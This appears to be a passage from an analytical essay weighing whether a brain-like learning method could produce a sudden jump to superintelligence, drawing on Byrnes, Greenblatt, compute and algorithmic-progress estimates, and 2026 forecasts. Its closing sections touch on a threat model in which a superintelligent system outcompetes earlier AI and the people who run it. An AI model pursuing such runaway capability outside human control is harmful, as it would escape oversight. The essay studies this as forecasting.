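Byrnes expects one discovery followed by very little further work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that getting from a brain-like system's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could complete even the upper estimate in two years. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario assumes that the same progress would take millions of person-years with LLMs.

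Byrnes traces the difference to imitation. LLMs learn mostly by imitating human text, which gives them useful skills early but, he thinks, makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would start from nothing and have to work things out for itself. Few people would notice it until it did something that LLMs couldn't, and to do that it would need language and the ability to do serious intellectual work. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let the system get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence. Once it got that far, developers could add neurons, run it faster and make copies. He doesn't rule out a single training run that begins with an unimpressive system and ends with a superintelligent one.

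He borrows a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think that improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that AIs doing the research will supply enough effort to make progress fast anyway. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once the right method exists, so the jump he predicts doesn't require an AI that improves itself, though self-improvement could shorten it.

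He also challenges people who expect gradual progress to name something that would keep the system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work while still letting it do impressive things.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that the obstacle would be compute efficiency. He expects early versions of a new method to need perhaps 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, though they would already beat people at some specific tasks. Companies would run these versions on the big clusters they built for LLMs, and improving the method would take time. He thinks someone with a much bigger cluster will have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

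Whether anyone could train such an inefficient version depends on how much compute the brain uses. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, 1,000 lifetimes of compute come to 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what GPT-4's training took. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they come to twice Grok 4's training compute, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, to 200 times Grok 4's. So at the low and middle estimates, large companies could train the inefficient version soon after someone had the idea, as Greenblatt expects. At the high estimate, they would have to wait for better algorithms or much bigger clusters.

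Byrnes compares a brain-like learner to the self-taught game program AlphaZero. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. Greenblatt replies that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He also notes that in one training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the program's rating rose between hours 15 and 40 from about that of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above that of the best. Total training compute grew less than threefold over that period. He estimates that the gain equals about 1.9 standard deviations of skill among Go players.

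At that rate, ten times more compute adds about four standard deviations. Greenblatt thinks a single run makes progress look too fast, since the final version used a larger network and far more training, so he gives a range of two to four. For future AI at the level of top human experts, he expects ten times more compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. Moving three standard deviations beyond the best human would then take about 300 times more compute, compared with 6 to 30 times at the rates for Go. If a learner were already as efficient as a brain, 300 times its compute would be less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute at the low brain estimate, and so no obstacle. At the high estimate, it would be 60 times Grok 4's.

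Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a new method with imitation. They could add 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human writing, which the brain never gets, and the system would become useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would do harm. Someone who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and a module that made them repeat it instead would hinder understanding. Greenblatt answers that LLMs do more than repeat, because training on random computer code makes them better in many other settings. The mathematical results of 2026 support him, since the models behind them began by imitating text, but the results don't show that imitation would combine well with whatever the cortex does.

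In the same exchange, Byrnes also compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo itself. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy leads to a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. LLMs would first take over a large share of human work, and the new method would then overtake them within a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. The change would still be fast, but it wouldn't start with a small group using a few chips.

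### How quickly have algorithms improved?

If early versions of a brain-like learner are 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, the time to close the gap is

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(improvement per year)

Published rates for LLMs run from 1.3 to 60 times a year, largely because they measure different things.

| What the rate measures | Improvement per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
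| Core learning algorithm since the transformer | 1.3 times | 26 |
| All changes to algorithms from 2017 to 2025, at a fixed, small amount of compute | 1.9 times | 11 |
| Compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 6.3 |
| All training, including better data and reasoning | 10 times | 3 |
| Catching up with a level that another model has reached | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 |

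The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. It means the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.5 to 64 times a year. In February 2026 Ho gave a personal best guess of ten times a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The highest rates are from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a set of benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the least training compute used to reach that score fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Rates for single scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000, which reflects how few models each rate is based on. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a bigger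 one. Epoch AI notes that an early model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. The first brain-like learner would have no more advanced model of its own kind to learn from.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on the idea that these rates reflect a steady flow of new algorithms. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for text, with different amounts of compute. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. So the benefit of a single invention grew as companies built bigger clusters, and outside observers would have counted that growth as new algorithmic progress.

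Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that from 2017 to 2025, algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. These totals depend on a long extrapolation, from experiments using at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²³. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a fixed twofold gain, while later papers report gains of 7 to 20 times that grow with scale.

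Byrnes drew on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He allows an efficiency gain of up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes combined, and twofold for changes the paper left out. Together these come to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training LLMs and wrote the post quickly.

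He checked his estimate against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (code tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

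A fivefold gain over seven years is 26% a year, close to his estimate. But he chose these factors to see whether his account could fit the total, and nobody has measured them separately.

Dario Amodei's 2025 guess was far higher, at about fourfold a year. Byrnes points out that this would compound to 16,000-fold in seven years, and suspects that some of it counts the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its chips drop from 60% to 40% of their peak speed because they have to communicate more. If engineers then get them back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the chips are used no better than before and the added chips already count as growth in compute.

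Critics in the comments objected that the 30% figure excludes too much, especially the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason through hard problems. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much compute to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests. A rate that leaves out such changes measures how fast people refine one kind of system and is weak evidence of how often they find a better one.

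### What the slow rates could mean

Most of the faster rates don't carry over well to a brain-like learner. Such a learner is supposed to need little data, so better data would help it less. That leaves the slow rates. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, Greenblatt's gap would take 26 years to close.

Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same number. If thousands of researchers have improved the core of the transformer less than tenfold since 2018, then the early transformer was already close to the best that its kind of system can do. By analogy, the first working version of the brain's method would also be close to its best, leaving no 1,000-fold gap to close. Byrnes cites Paul Christiano, who otherwise expects gradual progress but said in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and tools of 2017, could plausibly have nearly matched 2017's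 best machine learning in three years, or 60 person-years of work.

Byrnes's own figures allow for a larger gap, however. He thinks tuning careless early code to its hardware can make it about 20 times faster. With a further tenfold gain from improving the core algorithm, the first version of a new method could be up to 200 times less efficient than a mature one. On these figures, he and Greenblatt disagree mostly about how long the improvements would take. Byrnes expects them to come quickly, because researchers could test each idea on a few chips. If the high estimate of the brain's compute is right, a full test would take a large data centre and the work would go much more slowly.

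Algorithmic gains that grow with compute also make a sudden jump more likely than the historical record suggests. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer had about a 91-fold advantage over the LSTM at the compute developers used in 2017. The rest of its advantage took several years to appear because the larger clusters it needed didn't exist yet. Forethought points out that the later someone finds such an algorithm, the larger its immediate gain. If someone found an algorithm like the transformer in 2027, developers could run it on huge clusters right away, and its whole advantage might appear within months.

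### Wouldn't someone have found it already?

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so they might be expected to have found a much better method already if one existed. This objection is strongest at the low brain estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s, which also implies the largest overhang. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 30 times as much compute as a lifetime's learning would take at that rate, so researchers have had enough hardware to try a brain-like method for years. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, hardly anyone could have afforded the compute for one full attempt before 2025.

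In 2025, Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven at the time. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars would have produced a proof. He added that the proof needn't be long and intricate, since many proofs are hard to discover but elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he posted a four-page note rather than an ordinary paper, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler problem towards a setting where two ideas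 might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

The proof supports Byrnes's point that a long search can fail even when there is something to find. It also shows that steady progress in AI can lead to a sudden discovery. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the share of the relevant points proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The whole problem was solved three months later.

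Other parts of the comparison now look weaker. Heavy investment did help, because a person working with a frontier LLM produced the proof. The proof also doesn't show that the missing idea was simple. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that nobody has yet written a complete explanation for human readers. A short version may still emerge, since computer-checked proofs spell out every step and are much longer than ordinary ones.

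A learning algorithm is also harder to check than a proof. Mathematicians can verify a proof with Lean, while engineers have to train a new network to find out whether it learns like a person. Even then, a good design that is missing one part may perform no better than a bad one. But the existence of people shows that this kind of learning is possible, whereas nobody could be certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

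### AI researchers doing the search

By late 2026 LLMs were contributing far more to AI research than the ordinary tools Byrnes had compared them to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure how much AI speeds up the company's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. With models from all developers included, the estimate was only 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders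 can't check much of the reasoning.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if those humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

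These forecasts have moved by years within months, so they are a poor guide to any particular date, even though the changes reflect real news. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought Kokotajlo's estimate forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now infers a speed-up from METR's report that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

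The speed-up also concerns improvements to LLMs, which may be easier than inventing a different way to learn. How well AI could search for a new way to learn depends on how many ideas it can test. With 1% of the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a company could do about 30,000 training runs a year, each using as much compute as a brain does in 30 years, if the low estimate of the brain's compute is right. It could do about 300 at the middle estimate and 3 at the high one. At the low estimate, a large team of AI agents could try a huge number of designs, including combinations of parts that do nothing on their own.

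Forecasters often describe the effect of research effort on LLM efficiency with an exponent r, where each doubling of the total research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is greater than 1, AI systems that do research can speed up progress by improving their own software, without new chips. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho argues that these estimates count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, and he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. A method that worked at small scale would largely avoid this bottleneck.

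Once AI agents do the research, Byrnes's 30 person-years of work could take little calendar time. Ten thousand agents working at human speed would finish it in six hours if they could divide it perfectly, but some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Training runs also take time. With a few runs of two weeks each, the final stage would last months, which most people would still consider sudden.

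### A new method on existing clusters

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued that needing a new method doesn't put AGI safely far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so an equally important idea might take another nine. Deep learning in its modern form is 16 years old. The rule can be written as

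chance of waiting longer than t years = T ÷ (T + t)

where T is the time since the last such discovery. For the transformer, this gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years. For deep learning, it gives the same chance within about five.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as important as the transformer, and more than 48 years for something as important as deep learning. These estimates are very rough because each comes from a single date. Alexander thinks they are more likely to be too long than too short, because there are many more AI researchers than before and AI is starting to contribute to the research.

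His point about hardware is stronger. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. A new method could run on the existing chips and data centres, so a company willing to bet on it could quickly train a network the size of a human brain. This would remove one of the delays that made earlier progress gradual, provided the method suits GPUs.

Even so, Alexander expects a fairly smooth trend. Companies have little reason to risk a new method while bigger LLMs keep getting better. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have. Progress would then continue from where it stopped at about the same rate, so even a sudden change in method wouldn't bring much of a jump in ability.

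### Could LLMs make the brain's method unnecessary?

LLMs might also reach superintelligence without a brain-like method. Byrnes thinks they won't, but accepts that he could be wrong. If he is, AI would already be better than any human expert when a brain-like method arrived, and the gain in ability would be much smaller than the jump he describes.

Efficiency would still be valuable, because companies would want systems that cost less to train and could learn a new job from a few days' experience, particularly where there is little data. That demand might lead an AI that was already a superhuman researcher to find the brain's method, or a better one unrelated to the brain.

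Byrnes argues that earlier, weaker AI wouldn't make the later jump safe, because a far more capable system could still outcompete everything before it. Whether it could depends on how capable the earlier systems were. Superhuman LLMs could help defend against newer systems, and their owners could run any new algorithm on their own clusters as soon as they learned of it. But if the low estimate of the brain's compute is right, human-level systems would be cheap enough for small groups to train once the method was public, even if LLMs had reached that level years before.
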